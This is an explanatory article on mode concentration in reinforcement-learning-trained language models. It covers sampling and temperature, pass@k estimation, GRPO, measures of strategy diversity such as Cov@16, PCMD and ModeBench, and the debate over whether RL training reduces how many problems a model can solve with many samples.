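# Mode concentration in RL-trained language models: why repeated sampling explores one reasoning strategy rather than many

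## Background: how reasoning models are trained and sampled

Mode concentration, also known as mode collapse or diversity collapse, occurs when a language model concentrates its probability on a few ways of solving a problem, at the expense of others that would also work. It appears in models trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts, a scoring rule grades them, and an update makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. This training usually makes a model more likely to be right on the first try. It can also make the model give much the same solution each time someone repeats the question, which matters because repeating the question is a standard way to get better results from a model.

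### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response, so for any fixed prompt the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution the policy. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) describe text generation in the terms of standard reinforcement learning theory. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the text with that token added.

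To sample a response, software picks each token at random in proportion to its probability, appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next token's probabilities. Two runs on the same prompt can diverge wherever more than one token has an appreciable probability, and from then on the model conditions on different text in each run.

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. The model computes a raw score z for each candidate token, and at temperature T the token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T). At T = 1 the probabilities are the ones the model learned. Lowering T shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1, they have 94% and 6% at T = 0.5, and 67% and 33% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches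 100%, and every run produces the same output.

The best temperature depends on how many attempts the model gets. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested versions of Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. For a version with 679 million parameters, a temperature of 0.2 worked best when the model got one sample, and 0.8 worked best when it got 100 and only one had to be correct. With 100 samples, the greater variety of programs makes up for their somewhat lower quality.

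### Why people draw many samples

The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) used up to 10,000 samples per problem. It distinguishes coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct, from precision, how reliably one can find the correct sample among those generated.

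When a program can check each sample, only coverage matters. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real GitHub issues with tests, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model also solved more issues than one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at less than a quarter of the price. Repeated sampling is still a current method, although all these models are long out of date.

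Without a checker, the usual fallback is a majority vote, which picks the most common final answer among the samples. Its accuracy stops improving early. When Brown and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition-style word problems, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. Over the same range, the largest accuracy gain from voting or a learned scoring model was from 40.50% to 41.41%. More samples only make it clearer which answer the model gives most often. A checker could identify a correct answer that appears once in a thousand samples, but a majority vote would discard it.

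### pass@k

The standard score for repeated sampling is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. Let p be the chance that a single sample solves a given problem. All k independent samples fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the benchmark score is the average over problems. At k = 1 this is ordinary accuracy.

Nobody knows p exactly, so evaluators have to estimate. Drawing k samples once and noting whether any passed gives a noisy result. Chen and colleagues instead drew n samples per problem (200 in their case), counted the c correct ones, and computed

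1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible k-sample subsets that contain no correct sample. The estimator therefore averages over every set of k that one could pick from the samples in hand, and it is unbiased: over many repetitions it neither overshoots nor undershoots.

Substituting the observed rate c/n for p in the first formula gives an estimate that is too low on average when k is above 1, because (1 − p)^k is convex in p and errors in the observed rate do not cancel out. With 10 samples, one of them correct, and k = 5, this substitution gives 41%, while the unbiased estimator gives 50%.

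### One step of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model using scores from an automatic checker, or verifier. The verifier gives a response 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Mathematics and programming suit the method because a program can compare a final number with the known answer or run code against tests.

The best-documented example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from its DeepSeek-V3 base model without first having it imitate written solutions. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that each training step used 32 questions. The model produced 16 complete responses, called rollouts, to each question at temperature 1, for a total of 512 rollouts per step. DeepSeek then used rules to score the final answers, with an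 extra reward for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. The content of the reasoning did not affect the score.

The next part of the step turns scores into training signals. DeepSeek used an algorithm of its own, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each rollout with the others for the same question. If r is a rollout's reward, its advantage is

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

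If 4 of 16 rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is +3.87. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the verifier provides no training signal for that question.

Finally, the update changes the model's weights so that tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage become less probable. The verifier scores only the complete response, so GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, including the tokens of a false start. Two further terms limit the change. One clips the ratio between a response's new and old probability, which removes the incentive to change that probability much further once it has moved a set amount. The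 other, a KL penalty, grows as the model diverges from a reference copy of itself. The cycle then repeats with new rollouts. This training is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from responses it has just produced.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through 10,400 such steps. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, its pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over its samples reached 86.7%. Most research on mode concentration now involves GRPO or its variants.

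One of those variants, Dr. GRPO (2025), removes the division by the standard deviation from the advantage formula. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this division inflates the signal from questions on which nearly all rollouts agree. Removing it also weakens the signal from hard questions that the model has only just begun to solve, which may be the questions it can learn the most from.

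With either formula, four correct rollouts for one question get the same advantage whether they use four different methods or all use the same one. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) starts from this property.

### Wording, strategy and final answer

There are different ways to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. One is to subtract the 50 multiples of 2 and the 20 multiples of 5, then add back the 10 multiples of both, which were subtracted twice. This gives 100 − 50 − 20 + 10 = 40. Another is to count the numbers that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, since these are exactly the ones that qualify. There are four in every ten, so the answer is again 40.

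These are two distinct ways of solving the problem, called strategies or reasoning modes. A response that first adds up the numbers to exclude (50 + 20 − 10 = 60) and then subtracts from 100 is worded differently from the first solution but uses the same strategy. A response that omits the step of adding back the 10 also uses that strategy, even though it arrives at a different answer, 30.

Responses can thus vary in wording, strategy or final answer, and variety at one level is little evidence of variety at the others. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) makes much the same distinctions. It uses a language model to compare sets of answers, and instructs the model to count a different algorithm, equation setup or proof strategy as a new approach, but to ignore new phrasing, new variable names and different final answers that come from one method. Borderline cases remain, since someone has to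 decide how different two derivations must be to count as separate strategies.

When a task has several right answers, it is natural to count each answer as a mode. A map-colouring puzzle, for example, may have six valid colourings. The benchmark that d'Aliberti and colleagues built includes algebra problems, where a mode is a route to a shared answer, and graph-colouring problems, where each valid colouring is a mode.

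Confusing differences in wording with differences in strategy can reverse a conclusion about diversity. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) compared standard diversity scores with human judgements and found that two solutions with the same approach could score as more diverse than two with different approaches. It also found that training methods meant to preserve diversity often increased variation in phrasing while the number of approaches fell.

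### What concentration costs: a worked example

Different strategies solve different problems. Checking last digits is a quick way to count the numbers from 1 to 100 divisible by neither 2 nor 5, but it doesn't work for 3 and 7. Subtracting the multiples of each and adding back the multiples of both still works (100 − 33 − 14 + 4 = 57). Suppose that on a test of 100 problems, strategy A always solves 80 and never solves the other 20, while strategy B solves exactly those 20. A balanced model picks each strategy half the time on every problem, and a concentrated model picks A 99% of the time.

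| | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass@8 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (50% A, 50% B) | 50.0% | 87.5% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Concentrated (99% A, 1% B) | 79.4% | 80.6% | 81.5% | 92.7% |

With one sample, the concentrated model solves far more problems than the balanced model. By the third sample it solves fewer, and it would need about 390 samples to match the balanced model's result with eight. Nearly all its extra samples repeat A, which adds nothing on the 80 problems A has already solved and fails again on the other 20.

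The average pass@1 doesn't show this. If every problem were equally hard, a pass@1 of 79.4% would give a pass@8 of almost exactly 100%. The actual pass@8 is 81.5%, because nearly all the successes fall on the same 80 problems every time.

The balanced model's advantage depends on having a verifier. If the wrong strategy always yields the same wrong answer, a majority vote over eight of the balanced model's samples is right only half the time, no better than one sample. Concentration on A is therefore an improvement for a user who takes a single answer or can only vote. Training could also raise pass@1 by teaching a model to recognise which strategy each problem calls for. Such a model would score 100% on the first try and still use both strategies. An evaluator therefore cannot tell from a rise in pass@1 alone whether a model has learned to choose the right strategy for each problem or to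 favour the one that works most often.

### Earlier reports from training on human preferences

Researchers noticed the narrowing before RLVR became prominent, in models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward comes from a second model that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. Scattered reports of reduced variety appeared in 2021 and 2022. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) then systematically compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate written examples. Models based on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA summarised 500 Reddit posts, 16 times each. The RLHF model's summaries of a given post were much more alike than the SFT model's, both in their word sequences and in a numerical comparison of their meaning. A test for logical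 contradictions between summaries found no real difference. Initial experiments on general instruction-following didn't either, perhaps because the measures suited short texts. These results showed a loss of variety in what the model wrote, but because a summary has no strategy in the sense that a proof does, they left open whether reinforcement learning also reduces the number of ways a model solves a problem.

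## Counting strategies, and how far training reduces the count

Counting the ways a model solves a problem requires a rule for when two correct responses differ. Some researchers have a human or machine reader group written solutions that share an idea. This works on ordinary mathematics, but many of the groupings are debatable. Other researchers build tasks in which a program can identify the solution each response reached. This avoids debate during measurement because the designers have already decided what counts as different.

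### When two correct solutions differ

*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* defines approach-level diversity as the variety of strategies among correct solutions to a problem. It counts two solutions as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in the mathematical tools they use (such as algebra or geometry), the way they set up the problem (such as direct substitution or an auxiliary function), or their viewpoint (such as coordinates or classical geometry).

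People apply this definition fairly consistently. Seventeen annotators with engineering-related degrees labelled 80 pairs of correct solutions to MATH problems, with two annotators per pair. They agreed on 80% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Agreement was 91% in intermediate algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability, so counts of strategies are less certain in those subjects.

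The study then tested five common diversity scores. Two compare word sequences, and a third measures the distance between embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes to represent a text's meaning. The fourth is the share of equations that are distinct, and the fifth splits each solution into steps and compares the steps' embeddings.

Two features of mathematical writing distort such scores. Correct solutions share a lot of text whatever their approach, because they restate the same conditions and set up the same quantities. On problems with more shared text, the word-sequence and embedding scores were much worse at separating approaches. Rewording causes the opposite error, because even small changes, such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, made solutions with the same approach look different.

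In a further test, the researchers compared pairs of four-solution sets in which one set covered one more approach than the other. The scores usually ranked the sets correctly when they covered one and two approaches, but did much worse with two and three, or three and four. A drop in such a score can therefore reveal a collapse to a single approach, but the scores are much less reliable for detecting smaller losses.

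### Counting approaches with an AI judge

To count approaches on a larger scale, the researchers had GPT-5.2 sort each problem's correct solutions into groups. They instructed it to merge groups when in doubt, because earlier versions of the prompt had led it to separate solutions over differences in notation. With the final prompt, GPT-5.2 matched 85% of the human labels. It differed from the annotators on only two of the 64 pairs where both annotators agreed.

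The researchers kept only problems that a small model could solve in at least three distinct ways, because a problem with only one workable approach can't show a loss of variety. About a third of the MATH training problems qualified, as did 49% of OlympiadBench, a harder competition set, but only 9 of the 1,319 problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

Their main measure, Cov@16, is the expected number of different approaches among 16 correct solutions. After 100 steps of GRPO on MATH, it fell from 2.30 to 1.79 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 1.96 to 1.76 for Qwen2.5-7B. Since any set of solutions contains at least one approach, only those beyond the first can be lost. The 3B model lost about 40% of these and the 7B model about 20%. The 3B result held up when the researchers repeated the training with three random seeds (1.71 on average) and when they replaced GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet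 5 as the judge (2.13 to 1.79). In a run of 200 steps, Cov@16 fell further, to 1.45.

DIVER, a variant of this training meant to preserve variety, adds a reward for solutions whose text differs from the others. Textual variety rose between steps 25 and 100, but 80.6% of the increase came from pairs of solutions using the same approach. Over three seeds, the DIVER models averaged 1.61 approaches, no better than plain GRPO. Rewarding an AI judge's count of approaches also failed.

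The researchers measured Cov@16 only on problems that every version of the 3B model solved at least 16 times in 64 attempts. The figures therefore describe problems these models already solve fairly often, and leave out those where an alternative strategy would matter most.

### What additional approaches are worth

The study also tested whether repeated sampling benefits from a variety of approaches. GPT-5.2 proposed several approaches to each problem, and a smaller model wrote solutions following each one. The researchers built sets of 16 solutions that covered one, two or four approaches. They chose the approaches at random, so the expected quality of a single solution was the same in every set.

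| Accuracy with 16 solutions: one approach → four | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one correct (pass@16) | 81.7% → 86.2% | 69.3% → 77.0% | 83.9% → 89.2% |
| Solution picked by a scoring model | 67.0% → 72.7% | 46.5% → 54.9% | 72.6% → 78.8% |
| Majority vote | 58.1% → 64.9% | 45.0% → 57.4% | 65.2% → 71.6% |

For Llama and GPT-4o-mini, sampling four solutions from four different approaches solved about as many problems as sampling eight from one approach.

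Majority voting gained the most, probably because mistaken solutions from different approaches gave different answers, which split the wrong votes. This differs from the earlier example of strategies A and B, where the wrong strategy always gave the same wrong answer.

The gains were smaller when the model had to think of the approaches itself, with GPT-4o-mini's pass@16 rising from 84.6% to 86.7%. A model must also be able to carry out an approach. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-4B on sets of solutions with different approaches, and another on sets that varied only in presentation. On problems where the model could carry out the alternative approaches, the first copy was 11.7 percentage points more accurate than the second. On 30 problems where only a stronger model could carry them out, the advantage was 3.5 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

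### ModeBench: a verifier that identifies the solution

d'Aliberti and colleagues avoid the need for a judge. In their benchmark, ModeBench, the verifier returns either "failure" or a label for the mode that the response reached. Two correct responses count as the same mode exactly when their labels match. There are five kinds of task, each with five difficulty levels.

| Task | What the model writes | What counts as a mode | Average known modes, level 1 |
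|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Colours for the blank points of a partly coloured graph | The colouring | 6.3 |
| Countdown | An arithmetic expression that equals a target | The calculation, ignoring the order of terms in sums and products | 4.5 |
| Python | A one-line function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | The list of divisors returned | 229 |
| MathIR | A sequence of moves, chosen from a menu, that solves an equation | The series of equations along the way | 5 |
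| PantryPlan | A choice of ingredients that meets nutritional limits | The set of ingredients | 18.2 |

Only Countdown and MathIR distinguish routes to the same result. In the other tasks, a new mode need not involve a different idea.

In the Python task, the number of modes can differ greatly from the number of strategies. One problem asks for a divisor of each of 18, 82, 91 and 93, excluding 1 and the number itself. There are four choices for 18 and two for each of the others, so 32 lists are valid. A function that finds the smallest divisor returns just one of these lists, and to produce many of the others, a programmer would have to treat particular numbers as special cases for no good reason. Conversely, two programs with quite different logic count as one mode if they return the same list.

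### Separating variety from accuracy

The obvious measure of variety is the number of distinct correct modes in K samples, or distinct@K. Let P be the chance that a response is correct, and let q_c be the share of correct responses that use mode c. The expected count is

distinct@K = Σ_c [1 − (1 − P·q_c)^K]

Each term is the chance that mode c appears at least once. Because P is in every term, a model that becomes more accurate can score higher even as its correct responses become less varied.

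Suppose a model is initially right 10% of the time, and its correct responses are split evenly between two modes. After training, it is right 90% of the time, but 90% of its correct responses use the same mode. Its distinct@8 rises from 0.67 to 1.53.

To remove the effect of accuracy, d'Aliberti and colleagues use pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD), the chance that two correct responses use different modes:

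PCMD = 1 − Σ_c q_c²

In the example, PCMD falls from 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.50 to 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18. The effective number of modes, 1/(1 − PCMD), is the number of equally common modes that would give the same PCMD. It falls from 2 to 1.22.

The researchers estimate PCMD as the fraction of pairs of correct responses that use different modes. If six of eight responses are correct, and five of those use one mode and the sixth uses another, 5 of the 15 pairs differ, so the estimate is 5/15, or 0.33.

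PCMD gives little weight to rare modes. If a model uses one mode 99% of the time and another 1%, its PCMD is 0.02, almost the same as if the second mode had vanished, even though several hundred samples would probably include that mode. PCMD can also only be computed for problems with at least two correct responses. As training makes a model more accurate, more problems qualify, so the averages before and after training can cover somewhat different problems.

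### Before and after training on ModeBench

For the main before-and-after comparison, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on each of the five tasks with GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL (which gives more weight to correct rollouts when they are rare). Average PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of task and algorithm. On the Python task, the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 after training with Dr. GRPO.

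Smaller models lost variety too. Under GRPO and Dr. GRPO, PCMD fell by about 99% on average for Qwen2.5-0.5B, and by 51% to 65% for Falcon3-1B and Qwen2.5-3B. As in the worked example, overall distinct@8 sometimes rose because accuracy had improved. To check whether small samples had missed modes, the researchers drew 64 new responses per problem on graph colouring and PantryPlan. PCMD was lower after Dr. GRPO in all 30 training runs.

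In the most extreme case, training eliminated variation in wording as well as in modes. Before training on the Python task, nearly all of Qwen2.5-0.5B's eight responses to a problem were different strings. By the end of training with Dr. GRPO, the eight responses to each problem were identical.

These experiments may exaggerate what happens in larger training runs. The models were small, they were prompted for an answer without any explanation, and training went through the same 384 problems eight times.

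### Reasoning routes on standard benchmarks

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested a larger model on standard benchmarks with full written reasoning. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems, then gave the original and trained models 240 questions from mathematics, science and programming benchmarks. Each model answered every question 16 times.

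To count "reasoning routes", a language model first described the strategy in each response. It then grouped the descriptions for each question, without knowing which model had written each response or whether it was correct. Another model checked both steps. Two responses counted as different routes only if their strategies differed, for example if one searched every case and the other simplified the problem algebraically.

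The average number of routes per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, a drop of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.78). It fell on all six benchmarks, and most on the programming ones, even though the training data contained only mathematics.

One programming problem is to find the smallest difference between two numbers that are at least a given number of positions apart in a list. Eight of the original model's responses used binary search, which finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the search range. Six compared pairs directly, and two sorted the positions by value. All 16 of the trained model's responses used binary search.

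Of the trained model's 3,840 responses, 487 (12.7%) followed a route that appeared in none of the original model's 16 responses to the same question. On a question about finding two patterns near each other in a text, all 16 of the original model's responses compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's responses used binary search. Training can therefore make a different route dominant, as well as strengthen the route that was already most common.

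The 12.7% does not show that training created new strategies, because a strategy that the original model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses. A second set of 16 responses from the original model would also contain some strategies missing from the first. The pattern-matching example is stronger evidence of a real change in frequency. If the original model had used binary search more than about 17% of the time, the chance of seeing none in 16 responses would have been less than 5%.

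The route count also includes incorrect and unfinished attempts. Some routes that disappeared may never have led to a right answer, in which case losing them would be an improvement. PCMD and Cov@16 avoid this by counting only correct responses. The route comparison covers only one pair of models.

### How early the narrowing begins

Tian, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *All Roads Lead to Rome*, measured variety throughout GRPO training of Qwen2.5-VL 3B and 7B, which take both images and text. At each step, they generated ten responses per validation question. Variety dropped sharply within the first 20 steps, when the models had seen only a small part of the training data.

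Their score is the average distance between embeddings of the written reasoning. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, this type of score was the worst of three at telling pairs with different approaches from pairs with the same one. The early drop could therefore reflect a loss of strategies, a rapid shift to a uniform writing style, or both. The approach counts for Qwen2.5-3B fell more slowly and were still falling between steps 100 and 200, but that was a different model trained on different data.

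Tian and colleagues give examples in which a model trained with reinforcement learning uses fewer strategies than its base model. On a question about counting many objects, the trained model counted them one by one in every response, while the base model sometimes used a quicker method of elimination. However, the researchers chose these examples from questions that the trained model got wrong.

### Frontier models

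d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven leading commercial and open models from 2026. Each gave eight responses to 1,920 ModeBench problems from the first three difficulty levels. The table's second column averages the task and level combinations with enough data for every model. The other two columns leave out Python.

| Model | Effective modes | Distinct modes in 8 responses, level 1 | Distinct modes in 8 responses, level 3 |
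|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.47 | 2.16 | 1.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.43 | 2.26 | 1.79 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.36 | 2.00 | 1.62 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.31 | 2.12 | 1.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.29 | 1.90 | 1.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.27 | 1.70 | 1.56 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.17 | 1.42 | 1.35 |

All seven models had fewer than 1.5 effective modes, and leaving out MathIR raises the highest figure only to 1.58. Low accuracy doesn't explain this, because outside Python each model solved at least 97% of the problems at every level within eight attempts. On level 3 graph colouring, all 1,024 of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses were correct, but eight responses to a problem contained only 1.16 distinct colourings on average. Two correct responses to the same problem gave the same colouring 95.1% of the time, compared with about 19% if the model had used all the valid colourings equally often.

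Drawing many more samples helped little. The researchers drew 512 responses from GPT-5.6 Sol for each of 480 problems. On graph colouring, the responses contained an average of 1.7 to 2.6 distinct colourings per problem, depending on the level. On Python, they contained an average of 1.3 to 3.8 distinct lists of divisors per problem, out of an average of more than 200 valid ones. A mode with a 1% chance per response would appear at least once in 512 responses more than 99% of the time, so nearly all the missing modes must have a chance below 1%.

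Increasing the number of responses from 256 to 512 added almost no modes on the harder MathIR and Python problems, but it added 0.6 to 0.7 modes on PantryPlan, where GPT-5.6 Sol had found about five to seven of the 16 or 17 known combinations.

At levels 2 and 3 of MathIR, GPT-5.6 Sol produced about one mode per problem even in 512 responses. The wording of the prompt explains part of the concentration on MathIR. Removing the prompt's guidance about the order of operations raised the average number of modes in eight correct responses by nearly 0.9. Turning off reasoning before answering raised PCMD from 0.15 to 0.36 for Grok 4.3 but lowered it from 0.23 to 0.15 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

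These results show that the models' answers are concentrated, but they do not establish that reinforcement learning was the cause, because the tests did not include the same models before that stage of training. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, have since released newer models, for which the figures may differ.

### Asking a model for several strategies

Sampling shows which strategies a model uses by default, but the model may know others that it rarely uses. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked four frontier models to solve 80 American competition problems using as many distinct strategies as possible. For comparison, they collected 217 strategies from solutions posted on Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics.

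When asked for a single solution, the models each solved 95% to 100% of the problems. When asked for several strategies, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 184 valid ones across the 80 problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 produced 152, GPT-5.4 produced 151 and Claude Opus 4.6 produced 110. Gemini found 69% of the human strategies, Claude found 46%, and all four models together found 81%. The shortfall was largest in geometry. The models also found 50 valid strategies that were not in the human collection, mostly in combinatorics and probability.

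Repeating the request produced new strategies, but fewer each time. On 20 of the problems, the four models' combined total rose from 144 strategies to 167 after a second run and 177 after a third. After three runs, the best single model had found 39 of the 55 human strategies for those problems.

The human collection is a demanding standard because it pools the work of many people, and one person might not think of all 217 strategies. Like the ModeBench results for frontier models, the comparison doesn't include the models as they were before reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether that training caused the shortfall. It does show that frontier models can often describe a second strategy on request, though they sometimes solve fewer problems when asked to do so. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 76 of the 80 problems when asked for one solution, but 69 when asked for several.

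## Whether the trained model solves fewer problems when sampled many times

A model can lose strategies during training and still solve the same problems, as long as a strategy it keeps works on each one. Problem coverage falls only if, for some problem, training removes every strategy that worked or makes them all too rare to appear in the samples. To test for this, researchers compare a model's pass@k before and after training, with k in the hundreds or thousands.

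### Base models overtake trained ones

The developers of GRPO noticed in 2024 that their training improved pass@1 more than pass@k. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined this systematically in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which started a dispute that is still going on. For mathematics, they mainly compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and LLaMA-3.1-8B to versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO. Both models in each pair received the same prompts, without worked examples, and produced up to 1,024 samples per problem at temperature 0.6.

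With one sample per problem, the trained models solved far more problems than the base models. As the number of samples, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32B base model was ahead by about 9% at k = 128. Two models known for strong AIME results began with a lead of nearly 30% over their base models but lost it as k increased. Tests on programming problems and on mathematics with images showed the same pattern.

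Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. On 51 programming problems, another model solved 23 before training and 20 after, including only one it hadn't solved before.

Yue and colleagues also ran GRPO themselves, training Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and testing it on 821 others from the same collection, Omni-MATH.

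| Training steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came afterwards. When the researchers compared algorithms, three alternatives to GRPO (PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++) finished slightly above the base model's pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test. Coverage therefore doesn't have to fall as soon as accuracy rises. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps go through the training set nearly 29 times, so some of the later loss may come from repeating a small set of problems.

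Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as random as the base model's didn't close the gap. Training on solutions written by a stronger model did raise pass@k above the base model's at every k. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model find solutions more efficiently but gives it no fundamentally new ones. As further evidence, they showed that the base model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's responses, though they checked this on only two AIME problems.

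### Lucky guesses

At large k, a high pass@k score may reflect a wide spread of answers more than an ability to solve the problems. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would be right once in a thousand tries on average, and its pass@1024 would be about 64%. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing reaches 99% after 16 samples.

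Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, attribute the base models' apparent advantage to this effect. They propose a stricter score, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a sample only if both its chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning, and its final answer are correct. A smaller model judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked its reliability by hand. On this score, the trained model DAPO-Qwen-32B beat its base model at every K up to 1,024.

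They also explain how a verifier that checks only final answers can improve the reasoning. Suppose 20% of rollouts for a question reason correctly, and that correct reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time. The mean reward is 0.26. Under GRPO's formula, the average advantage is +1.46 for rollouts with correct reasoning and −0.36 for those with flawed reasoning. Flawed reasoning is still rewarded when it reaches the right answer, but on average the update favours correct reasoning whenever it is more likely to reach that answer. This result is about the total probability of correct reasoning, which can rise even as a rare correct strategy disappears.

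Yue and colleagues read solutions by hand to check whether rare correct answers came from valid reasoning. Among GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, they found at least one correct answer with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 problems with the base model and 23 of 25 with the trained model. For AIME, they first removed problems that a model could occasionally guess without any reasoning. Of the hardest problems left, the base model had a valid solution for five of the six clear cases, and the trained model for four of six. Both models therefore solved most of these problems with valid reasoning at least once, though the samples are small.

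Programming offers a better test than mathematics because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues saw base models overtake trained ones on code as well, but Wen and colleagues cite another trained model that kept its lead on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming problems. Guessing inflates the base models' scores in mathematics, but it can't explain every case in which they outperform trained models.

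### Longer training on more kinds of task

Another reply is that the early experiments stopped too soon. In 2025, Liu and colleagues published ProRL, for which they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for an extended period on mathematics, code, science, instruction following and logic puzzles. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team suspected that earlier studies had stayed within one domain and ended before the model could explore much. *ProRL Summary*, an online digest, reports that the trained model beat its starting point by about 15% on mathematics and code, 25% on science and more than 50% on logic puzzles.

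Those figures are average gains, which could occur without any change in coverage. The ProRL team also reported that coverage widened, though it acknowledged losses in pass@k. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) later tested the ProRL model on problems meant to require abilities beyond a base model's, and the model did poorly even with 1,024 samples.

Longer training alone is unlikely to have widened ProRL's coverage, because more training steps reduced coverage in Yue and colleagues' run. ProRL's mixture of tasks is a more plausible reason, but the two projects differed in too many other ways to isolate its effect.

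### Results with 1,024 samples

Cheng and colleagues, whose counts of reasoning routes appear in the previous section, also measured coverage. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same mathematics problems, and a second version of the Qwen model on those problems plus 5,000 coding problems. The table gives pass@1024.

| Benchmark | Qwen base | Qwen, maths RL | Qwen, maths and code RL | Gemma base | Gemma, maths RL |
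|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 97.8% | 96.6% | 95.8% | 94.8% | 94.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 90.0% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 76.7% | 83.3% | 90.0% | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 63.1% | 63.7% | 60.5% | 55.7% | 54.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, multiple choice) | 100.0% | 97.5% | 98.5% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| BoxNet (planning) | 34.0% | 51.0% | 67.0% | 16.0% | 30.0% |

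Coverage is lower after training in 11 of the 18 comparisons with a base model and higher in the other seven. Many of the differences are weak evidence in either direction. Random guessing would score almost 100% on GPQA-Diamond with this many samples, so the base model's perfect score there doesn't demonstrate any scientific ability.

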